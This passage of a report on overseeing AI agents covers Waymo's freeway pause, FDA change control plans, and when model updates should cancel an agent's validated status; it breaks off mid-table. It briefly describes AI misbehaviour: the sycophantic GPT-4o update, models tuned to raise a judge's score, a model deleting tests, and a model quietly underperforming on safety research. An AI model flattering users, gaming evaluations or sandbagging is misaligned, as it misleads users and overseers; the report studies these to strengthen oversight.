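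Waymo also paused its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It continued carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no fix yet, so the interim remedy was to keep them off freeways.

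It was sensible to draw the line at freeways. Waymo's large analysis of crashes left them out, so its good record on city streets was little evidence of how its cars would handle closed freeway lanes, and the freeway incidents gave no strong reason to take the cars off city streets. The line was also easy to enforce, because a car's software can exclude a road from its routes. Waymo had taken a similar step after its cars had trouble with flooding, restricting them further in bad weather while it worked on a remedy, according to a NHTSA recall notice from the spring.

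The weak point was Waymo's return to freeways in June, nine days after it began installing the new software. The same kind of incident followed within months. The public counts don't show how many closures the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the software made the problem rarer. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV should ask how many closures cars running the new software encountered, and how many they entered, in tests with a driver ready to take over. Total freeway miles would be a poor substitute because most of them have no construction.

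### Who can stop the agent and who takes over

Waymo owns its whole fleet and can restrict it quickly, as it did within a day in May. It was slower in November, when its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after three of them had driven into a construction zone near Burlingame. The California DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, which is fast for a regulator, and before Waymo announced its wider pause. An organisation that depends on an agent for income may be able to act fastest and still wait too long, so somebody else should also have the power to stop the agent.

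At the clinic, any pharmacist or doctor who sees a dangerous order should be able to suspend the agent immediately, without asking the manager. Restarting it should have stricter requirements, including the agreement of the outside pharmacist who judges its results. The clinic should also know how to reach the supplier at night, since only the supplier can stop the same fault at other clinics.

How quickly an agent must be stopped when something goes wrong depends on how much it does. The clinic's agent handles about 20 requests on a working day, so a one-day delay exposes about 20 patients. An agent that pays 5,000 refunds an hour could do a lot of damage before anyone reads the alert, so it needs an automatic stop in the payment system, like the retailer's $2,000 daily limit.

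Stopping the agent also helps only if people can still do its work. At two minutes each, the clinic would need about 13 pharmacist hours a month to go back to reviewing all 400 requests, and more if the agent also stopped drafting orders. It could cover those hours by paying overtime or borrowing staff from another clinic.

Keeping people skilled enough to take the work back is harder. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI, before and after their hospitals introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But these doctors were still doing colonoscopies every week,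 so they had much more practice than a pharmacist who hasn't checked a routine renewal for a year.

The clinic could switch the agent off for one ordinary day every few months and have staff handle the requests themselves. They would find out how long the work takes and which passwords no longer work. If patients wait three days for their tablets, the clinic should restore some staff time before giving the agent more authority.

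## Changes approved in advance: the predetermined change control plan

When monitoring reveals a fault in a medical device, the maker usually wants to change the software, and in the United States it may need FDA's permission first. For a device cleared through 510(k), a significant change or a major change to the intended use requires a new application. The threshold is lower for high-risk devices with premarket approval, where most changes with any effect on safety or effectiveness require a supplement to the original application. For smaller changes, the maker generally only has to document what it did.

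This rule keeps products close to the versions FDA reviewed, but it makes improving them expensive. European law has a similar rule. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) notes that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell a model that never changes, even as its performance drifts.

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a device maker make changes that FDA authorised with the device without filing a new application, provided that each change passes tests set in advance. FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and, according to Covington, the first plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. Innolitics compares a plan to the programming practice of writing tests before code, except that the tests are approved in advance.

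### The three parts of a plan

FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains what the agency expects in plans for AI devices. FDA reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the reissued version, which includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

A plan starts with a description of modifications. FDA wants this to be a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, each of which should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to make it more accurate, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients the device already covers. The plan should also state how often the maker expects to update the device.

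The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects: data, retraining, performance tests and the update procedure.

For data, the maker describes how it will collect new cases, who will decide the right answer for each, and how it will keep the test cases away from the model's developers. FDA also asks how the maker will prevent bias if it uses the same test cases more than once. Suppose a maker tries 20 retrained models, none better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Models tested on the same cases tend to pass or fail together, so the actual chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

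For retraining, the protocol identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers the process, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in performance.

For performance tests, the maker fixes the measures, pass marks and statistical methods in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. Suppose a patient monitor originally detects 90% of emergencies, and an update passes if it loses no more than two percentage points. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and the monitor would then detect only 82.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because the total loss would be three points.

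The update procedure covers how the new version reaches users, how the maker tells them about it, and how the maker monitors it afterwards. FDA also asks whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version.

The last part of a plan is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the changes affect one another, and describes the effect of making them all. The need to assess these interactions is a good reason to keep the list of changes short, since three optional changes allow eight possible versions of the device and ten allow 1,024.

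Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through this process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the maker had to check that results for subgroups were no worse than before.

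### One device in the flowchart

The guidance has a flowchart for deciding whether a maker can use its plan for a change. If the plan lists the change and the maker has carried it out as the protocol requires, the maker documents the change and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker has to work out whether the change needs a new application.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions to help primary care clinicians diagnose them. The maker validated the software with one camera. The plan lets the maker add smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, if the software reaches a stated level of performance on them.

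The maker later wants to add two smartphones. The plan lists this kind of change, and the cameras on both phones meet the specification. The maker runs the tests in the protocol and finds performance statistically equivalent to the original. It updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without applying to FDA.

The same maker also wants to sell patients a version that would analyse a lesion and tell them to see a dermatologist. The plan does not list this change, so the maker follows the ordinary rules and asks whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It could, because FDA never considered the risks of patients using the software on their own. The maker therefore needs a new application, even if the image analysis is the same.

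A listed change can also fall outside the plan. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in the protocol. FDA would require a new application, because it approved the change on the understanding that a particular test would catch a bad version, and the maker did not run that test.

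### Failed tests, departures and labelling

If a new version fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and may not release the change. FDA allows another attempt if an investigation shows that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A corrupted data file would probably be such a cause. The exception could be abused, since a maker that wants to release an update has a reason to blame the test, and FDA normally isn't there when the maker decides.

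The penalties for ignoring a plan are more serious. A device that departs from its plan would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell, and FDA can ask a court to order the devices seized or the sales stopped. A maker may skip a change on its list, but it normally has to file a new application to alter the list or the tests.

The law also requires a maker using the device as a 510(k) predicate to rely on the version from before any changes under the plan, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application. Without this rule, a new product could get clearance by resembling a version that FDA had never examined.

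FDA wants the labelling to state that the device uses machine learning and has a change control plan, so that users know an update may alter its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. It should leave out planned changes not yet made, because describing them could mislead users about what their version can do.

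Users may not notice changes made under a plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at how makers planned to notify them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70% of the plans with a notification scheme relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions. Only 33% used a notice in the software itself, and 30% used direct correspondence. A pharmacist who has used a tool every day for a year is unlikely to reread its instructions.

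### Automatic updates and local versions

The FDA will consider plans in which the software updates itself without a person approving each new version. It recommends that makers limit how far the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before applying. As of November 2024 it had authorised no device that learns continuously, so makers have had little precedent.

A plan may also let versions differ between hospitals or even between patients. The maker must describe the local conditions that justify a change, and the labelling should reflect the version each site has. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the software for particular sites and installs the new version only there.

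Local versions can work better for the patients they serve, but there is less evidence about each one. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a device on 300 patients a year, and none sees a harmful error. If they all run the same version, the rule of three applies to 30,000 cases and gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the harmful error rate. If each hospital has its own version, the rule applies to only 300 cases and the bound is 1%. The versions will share most of their design, so a reasonable bound for each lies somewhere between the two. But a fault that retraining introduced at one hospital would appear only in that hospital's 300 cases.

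### How many devices have plans

Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 through 2025 had a plan. They called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and said the barriers were still unidentified. One likely barrier is that a plan adds work to the first application, when a small company most wants to get its product on sale, and is useful only if the maker later wants the changes it predicted.

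A newer count, in *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, found 170 devices of all kinds with plans as of April 2026, including 34 AI devices in radiology. FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so use is growing from a low base. Most of the planned changes in radiology were retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, and improving the algorithm.

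The published counts conflict. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. But the newer count leaves at most 12 radiology plans for all years other than 2025. FDA's own records may be part of the problem. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the public database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand. In every count, most AI devices have no plan.

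Outsiders also learn little about how the plans work. The radiology study scored the public summaries on eight points, and they averaged five. None described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would lead to retraining. FDA may have these details in confidential files, but a hospital choosing a device cannot see them.

### Europe, Japan and the international draft

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the maker set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act therefore provides for continuous learning, which FDA has approached more slowly.

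*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the maker must give about a future change. The EU's medical device law also defines a significant change differently from the Act, so a planned update might need no new assessment under the Act but still need one under device law. A proposed reform of the device law would close this gap by adding change control plans to it.

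In May 2026, EU negotiators reached a political agreement to amend the AI Act and postpone its high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Device makers will therefore have little experience with the exception for some time.

Since 2020, Japan has had a scheme for planned improvements called IDATEN. A maker asks the authorities to confirm its plan, then notifies them of each planned change instead of seeking another approval. FDA does not ask makers for routine notices of changes in its guidance. For most devices, it learns what a maker has changed when the maker next files an application. Japan's approach seems better for products that change often, because a regulator that receives a report of harm can tell which version the patient probably had.

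The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* in April 2026. It recommends that makers track their model versions and training data, especially for models that adapt in use. It lists poor version control and changes in third-party general-purpose models among the risks. But the IMDRF stresses that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance and does not imply that national rules are converging. It also warns that generative, autonomous and adaptive models may need considerations the draft does not cover.

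### Listing and testing changes to an agent

The maker of the clinic's prescription agent could write a plan for some changes quite easily:

| Planned change | Test before release | Similar change outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the questions to patients | Run 300 stored requests five times each, with no missed allergy | Ask about symptoms the agent does not handle now |
| Install a new release of the drug-interaction database | Flag all of 200 known dangerous combinations | Switch to a database that grades interactions differently |
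| Read labels from another pharmacy chain | Read 500 photographs at least as accurately as before | Accept a patient's description instead of a photograph |

Replacing the language model is much harder to plan for, because nobody knows what the next one will do differently. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". The problem is worse when a supplier updates the model on its own schedule.

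In one of FDA's examples, a maker retrains a patient monitor to detect emergencies better and finds that it can now also predict them. FDA would require a new application before the maker could advertise this ability. The maker can leave the ability out of its claims, but an agent may start to use a new ability on its own. If a new model begins to suggest dose changes while it renews prescriptions, the agent is acting outside its intended use, whatever the labelling says. A plan for an agent therefore needs tests for actions the agent should not take, as well as for the task the update was meant to improve.

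The tests also have to be large enough to catch rare errors. Suppose the prescription agent makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 cases, and an update passes if it makes none in 500. An update that tripled the error rate would still pass about 22% of the time, while one that left the rate unchanged would fail about 39% of the time. The maker could use far more cases or fill the test with difficult ones, but it has to decide this when it writes the plan, before it can know where the next version will be weak.

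A passing score can also become less meaningful when the maker uses it to choose the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses language models that grade the outputs of medical AI. If a maker trains or selects a new version because such a judge scores it highly, a high score from the same judge afterwards is weak evidence that patients will benefit. The new version may have learned to raise its score, for example by adding cautious phrases. FDA's guidance on change control plans requires separate test data and a justified method for determining the right answers, but sets no accuracy standard for these judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge helped to select, though it acknowledges that much of the evidence is recent and that the proposal needs testing. The proposal still seems sensible for an agent that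 prescribes, since the maker could have clinicians read a few hundred cases for far less than the cost of a clinical trial.

FDA has not decided how plans should apply to generative devices. In its August 2026 discussion paper, according to Arnold & Porter, it considers approaches ranging from documentation in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change, with plans as one option in between. It also suggests that makers could repeat the premarket benchmarks on a changed device. Repeating them would show whether the device had lost an ability that the original tests covered, but finding new abilities or faults would require new test cases.

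### Whether a plan could remove the human reviewer

A maker might hope to use a plan to widen an agent's autonomy. It would ask FDA to authorise the agent with a pharmacist approving every order, and the plan would list removing the pharmacist's approval as a future change if the agent has a good record.

The guidance never mentions such a move, but its rules leave very little room for it. By law, changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, and a device cleared through 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. FDA also says that a plan should generally leave the indications for use unchanged, because it would struggle to judge most such changes in advance. The exceptions it has in mind are modest, such as naming an additional component that works with the device.

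An agent authorised to draft orders for a pharmacist to approve would have a different use if it issued them alone. In FDA's closest example, the maker of skin lesion software needed a new application to offer it to patients without a clinician. Lenz notes that FDA's August discussion paper also treats supervised and fully autonomous action as separate levels of risk.

A maker might be able to remove the pharmacist's review under a plan if it asked FDA at the start to authorise an intended use that already includes unreviewed orders for certain drugs. It would release the agent with the pharmacist's approval still required, and the plan would state the results the agent must achieve before the maker removes that requirement. The guidance does not expressly forbid this, but FDA gives no example of it. Before any patient used the device, FDA would have to be satisfied that unreviewed orders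 would be safe if the agent passed the tests in the plan. FDA would probably refuse without strong evidence of this, and a maker that had such evidence might not need the supervised stage. The 510(k) route would be especially difficult because the maker would need a predicate that already acted without review.

European law may be more permissive. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker did not plan at the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Under a literal reading, a planned increase in autonomy would not qualify, even if it changed the intended purpose. A regulator might reject that reading, and device law could still require a new assessment.

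In the United States, a plan is more useful for improving an agent at its current level of autonomy than for giving it more. FDA's guidance gives the example of an ultrasound device that adjusts its own imaging settings while a clinician scans a patient's shoulder. The device already had this ability when FDA authorised it, and the plan only lets the maker improve how accurately it detects abnormalities. The maker of the prescription agent could likewise use a plan to improve the drafts that a pharmacist approves. To remove the pharmacist's approval step, the maker would have to file a new application, with the supervised record as part of its evidence.

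## Which updates should cancel validated status

A change control plan covers only the changes its maker predicted, and most organisations that use AI agents have no such plan. When part of an agent changes, these organisations have to decide for themselves how much of its validated status to keep. A reset is the loss of all or part of that status until the organisation repeats the relevant tests. The agent can often keep working in the meantime. At the clinic, for example, it could keep drafting orders while a pharmacist goes back to approving each one.

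### What can change in an agent

According to Crowell & Moring, FDA's August 2026 discussion paper names several parts of a generative device that can change, including the model, the prompts, the way the system retrieves information, and the guardrails. Agents also have tools, permissions and sometimes a memory. Each kind of change weakens different evidence:

- A new foundation model puts almost all evidence about behaviour in doubt, because the model interprets every message and chooses every action. Tests of a dose limit that the prescribing system enforces still hold.
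- Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. It can alter behaviour on tasks that the examples never mention, so earlier results on those tasks are in doubt too.
- New instructions weaken the results for the steps they govern and for any steps that follow. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a team that replaced a structured instruction with a looser one. The agent got worse at looking up accounts, the problem spread to later steps, and the team undid the edit within hours.
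- A changed tool weakens the results for tasks that use it. If a pharmacy's ordering system starts counting in boxes instead of tablets, an order for 30 means something new.
- Wider permissions leave the old results intact but provide no results for the new actions.
- Memory can change without any update. An agent that keeps notes on patients will have different notes in June from those it had when the clinic tested it in March, so the March results are weak evidence for patients it has since dealt with often.
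- A new data source weakens the results for every request that depends on looked-up facts.
- A looser safeguard weakens the record of harm, because that record shows how the model and the safeguard performed together. The clinic can at least count the orders that the safeguard used to block.
- New users or patients leave the agent as it was, but they weaken the claim that the tested cases resemble future ones.

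Wider permissions are easy to overlook as a reason to revalidate an agent, since an administrator can grant them by ticking a box, without changing the model. Suppose the online retailer raises its limit for unreviewed refunds from $40 to $250 after 10,000 correct small ones. None of those refunds shows how the agent handles a $200 claim, and customers have more reason to cheat when there is more to gain. The retailer should test the agent again at the higher limit, with employees approving each larger refund at first.

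### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 stored requests through the old and new versions of its agent. The old version handles 980 correctly and the new one 985. The new version may have fixed 15 of the old mistakes and made 10 new ones. If all 10 involve patients with kidney disease, the update has made those patients less safe even though overall accuracy improved.

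A regression, or negative flip, is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, which here is 10 out of 980, or about 1%.

Changing a data source can cause regressions even when the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the keyword search that fetched passages for a question-answering model with three newer search methods. The old search had found a relevant passage for 6,484 questions. Each new method failed to find one for about 2% of these questions, and those misses turned a right answer into a wrong one for 0.3% to 0.5% of the questions. A clinic that wants fewer than one harmful error in 1,000 cases can't ignore a change that makes three to five right answers wrong.

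Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found much higher rates when the model itself changed. They studied five updates to small open models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the new versions got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost 365 correct answers and gained about 428, so the average score rose by 2.1 points. On school maths problems, which the old version already did well, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers. The lower figure is probably a better guide to an agent that is already good at its task, especially because the models had to answer the exam questions without reasoning first.

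Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that would identify these cases in advance, such as low confidence in the new answer. No single sign worked across all tasks and updates, so the clinic can't rely on one to pick out the requests that need a pharmacist.

Simpler systems have the same problem. *Alteron* (2026) compared successive versions of text-classification software and, in 81 comparisons, flagged 16 regressions that standard accuracy measures had not revealed.

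Some apparent regressions are only luck, since a model's answers vary. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points. The new version became reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and in physics, more questions got worse than better. For the other pair, chance could explain the number of questions that got worse. Comparing one answer from each Llama version missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. This is another reason to run each case several times on both versions.

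There is less evidence about whole agents. *AgentSPEX* (2026) tested two coding agents on real software repairs, first with Claude Opus 4.5 and then with Opus 4.6. One agent's score fell from 78.0% to 71.2%. The other's fell by 1.2 points, which may be chance. *AgentSPEX* promotes a rival way of building agents, so its team had a reason to look for weaknesses in these two. Still, the same update affected the two agents differently, a difference that a supplier's own benchmark scores would not reveal.

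### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update had passed several kinds of test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scored it on stored questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also tried it by hand, and a small number of users tried it in ordinary conversations. The scores were generally good, and the users seemed to like it.

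None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well to it. Their reaction was a poor test for sycophancy, since people often enjoy flattery. The training had a similar weakness because it included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

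The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to announcing small updates and to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with volunteers.

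A rule that preserved validated status whenever an update passed its fixed tests would have preserved it for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's experts noticed something that wasn't reflected in the scores, so an organisation should let a reviewer's unease delay an update, even if the reviewer can't yet quantify it.

### Full reset or fixed tests

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest policy, which would cancel an agent's entire validation whenever a supplier releases a new version of the model behind it. The organisation would immediately suspend the agent, discard its baseline of normal behaviour, and reinstate the agent only after a new validation. For agents in two of the paper's tiers, no one could waive the rule.

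The case for a full reset is that nobody can predict what a new model will do differently. A full reset also avoids arguments about whether an update is important. But collecting the evidence again takes time. The clinic handles 60 routine blood pressure renewals a month, so a model that changed every six months would never have more than 360 clean cases. That is enough to rule out harmful error rates above about 0.8%, but not lower ones.

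How much a full reset disrupts work depends mostly on how much effort human review takes. The clinic could accept a reset because a pharmacist can check those renewals quickly. A company whose agent pays thousands of refunds an hour may be unable to go back to approving each one.

A much less demanding policy keeps the status if the new version passes a fixed set of tests, as a change control plan does for the changes it lists. The tests may take only an afternoon, and the supplier knows in advance what results the new version needs. This suits changes with narrow effects, such as a corrected entry in a drug database.

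For broader changes, the result depends on the quality of the tests. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) studied agents that update their own skills. Rewording the requests cut the pass rate by 26 percentage points under tests that demanded the exact old answer, but by 6 points under tests that checked for the required behaviour. In a separate trial of 600 updates, half of them harmful, the behaviour tests missed 11% of the harmful updates and wrongly rejected 8% of the others.

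Fixed tests can also preserve old mistakes. When the researchers recorded faulty outputs as correct, the tests later blocked 31% of correct fixes. A procedure for retiring outdated tests reduced this to 8%, while the rate of missed regressions rose by only one percentage point.

Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides the tests of old behaviour from the program that writes the agent's new instructions, so the program can't tailor the instructions to those tests. Testers should also keep a case after several versions have passed it, because a later version may still fail it. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 3 preserved a kind of test embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted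 every one, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again.

### Counting old evidence at a discount

A policy of partial carry-over lets old evidence count for less than new evidence. Statisticians can do this with the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000 for studies that build on earlier data. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at a given error rate p, to a power a between 0 and 1:

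updated belief about p ∝ starting belief × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × likelihood of new data

For counts of errors, this is the same as multiplying the old errors and the old cases by a. Suppose the clinic starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the old version made x₀ harmful errors in n₀ cases and the new one made x₁ in n₁, the estimated rate is

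(1 + a·x₀ + x₁) / (2 + a·n₀ + n₁)

Suppose the old version made two harmful errors in 4,000 cases and the new version has made none in 500. With a = 0.25, the old record counts as half an error in 1,000 cases, and the estimate is 1.5/1,502, or about 0.10%. The last column of this table gives the rate that the clinic can be 95% sure the agent does not exceed, if the value of a is right:

| Weight a | Old cases counted | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
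|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full reset) | 0 | 0.20% | 0.60% |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 1 (no reset) | 4,000 | 0.07% | 0.14% |

The new version made no errors in any row. The estimate is highest in the first row because 500 cases are not much evidence against high error rates, which the uniform prior treats as just as likely as low ones before any data are seen.

Partial carry-over is appealing because two versions of an agent usually have a lot in common, but nobody can work out the value of a from the old record, which shows how the old version behaved and not how closely the new one resembles it. The 500 new cases don't help much. As with the tests in a change control plan, a version that makes a harmful error in 0.3% of cases, six times the rate in the old record, would still pass about 22% of the time. Seeing two clean-looking records, the clinic might then set a to 1 and conclude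 that the rate was almost certainly below 0.14%.

If the new version fails in a way the old one never did, the old record is irrelevant to that failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse on some safety research, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. A longer old record makes the problem worse. With 40,000 old cases and a = 0.25, the discounted record would count as 10,000 cases and outweigh the 500 new ones.

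The clinic can protect itself by working backwards from the upper bound it needs. If that bound is 0.2%, the formula requires a to be at least about 0.45, so the clinic has to defend counting each old case as almost half a new one. That might be reasonable after a small edit to the instructions, but not after a change of model. The clinic should also choose the value of a before it sees the new results, and it could cap the discounted number of old cases at the number of new ones.

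Replaying old cases is often more useful than arguing about an update. If a clinic runs all 4,000 stored requests through the new version of its agent and gets the same order for 3,920 of them, the pharmacist's earlier verdicts on those orders still apply. The pharmacist has to read only the other 80, which takes less than three hours at two minutes each. Like any test on stored records, replay can't show how a patient would have answered a question the old version didn't ask. It also carries over any mistake the pharmacist missed the first time and can't reveal failures on new kinds of request.

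### Retuning during the Utah pilot

Doctronic has said it can tune its system to approve more requests. If it does so during the first phase of the Utah pilot, the state has to decide whether to restart the count of 250 patients.

In the pilot's first results, the system passed about 280 of every 1,000 cases to a physician, and physicians considered 87 of these referrals needlessly cautious. Suppose retuning made the system approve half of the 280 instead. Even if it chose perfectly, about 53 of the 140 new approvals would be cases that physicians thought needed a doctor. If it chose at random, about 97 would be.

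The count should restart for cases the earlier version would have escalated, because physicians have had no approvals of those cases to judge. For the rest, Doctronic could replay stored cases and keep the physicians' verdicts wherever the new version makes the same decision. Restarting the whole count would discourage the company from correcting needless escalations. If the count never restarted, the company could reach 250 patients with a version that escalates readily, then use that record to justify one that approves more.

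### When the supplier changes the model

An organisation can apply these policies only if it finds out about the change. Arnold & Porter notes that FDA has asked how device makers should detect a supplier's updates. A supplier can change more than the model's parameters. According to Hall Render, a supplier's model may affect what a device refuses to do and how it formats its answers. For instance, a stricter content policy might stop the clinic's agent from asking about opioids.

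FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would give FDA confidential information, and device makers could refer to it in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics reports that FDA's list of possible contents includes the origins of the training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of patients, and "update notification commitments". Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing this information would not authorise the model for any use in a device.

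The promise to announce updates would be the most useful part for deciding when to reset validated status, because a description of the model may be out of date after the next release. But developers don't have to file anything, and FDA acknowledges in its paper that they have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer attract medical customers. It advises device makers to negotiate notice of changes in their contracts now, though a small maker may not have the bargaining power to get it.

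Version pinning gives the customer some control. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends requesting a fixed version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", instead of a general name such as "gpt-4o", which the supplier can redirect to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine suppliers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name pointed to. At DeepSeek, one general name covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they received was the one used in the published safety tests.

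Pinning may not keep everything around the model the same either. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure, though random variation could also explain one failure in a small manual check. Suppliers also retire old versions, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Haiku on its own service in April 2026. Pinning therefore can't prevent a change of model, but it delays the change and gives the clinic time to test the replacement.

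Repeated tests can catch changes that nobody announces. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that uses very few tokens. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word, so the first word varies. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so the researchers find such prompts and keep checking whether the first word still varies.

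Daily monitoring of 53 online model services over 23 days detected lasting changes in eight. One supplier's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. The services were mostly cheap, so changes may be less common elsewhere. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service. An older method that uses the model's word probabilities is also sensitive to changes, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of reachable services provided those probabilities.

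These tests detect changes but don't measure whether patients are less safe. If a daily test raises an alarm, the clinic should go back to requiring approval before orders are released and have a pharmacist check the roughly 20 orders issued since the last normal result. It should also make sure its contract allows testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

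### Small changes that add up

A long series of updates that each look harmless can produce an agent that nobody has tested as a whole. *RADE* defines drift between two versions as the share of requests on which they choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing, escalating or acting. Suppose the clinic investigates only when an update drifts more than 2% from the previous version, and ten updates in a row each drift 1%. If they affect different requests, the tenth version will differ from the validated one on 10% of requests without triggering an investigation.

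As in a change control plan, the remedy is to compare each new version with both the last validated version and the version immediately before it. The clinic should also compare the orders themselves, because *RADE*'s measure would treat two orders for the same drug as the same outcome even if one had twice the dose.

The power prior can also account for accumulated changes. If every update halves the weight of earlier evidence, the original 4,000 cases count as only about 63 after six updates, so the agent's status depends almost entirely on recent cases.

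### Matching the reset to the change

Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded scheme for suppliers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would require disclosure. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that suppliers may tune their systems to whatever tests the scheme uses.

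The table below applies the same idea to organisations that use agents. Its proposals are inferences from the evidence above, and no regulator has adopted them as rules.

| Change | Proposed reset | What restores the status |
|---|---|---|
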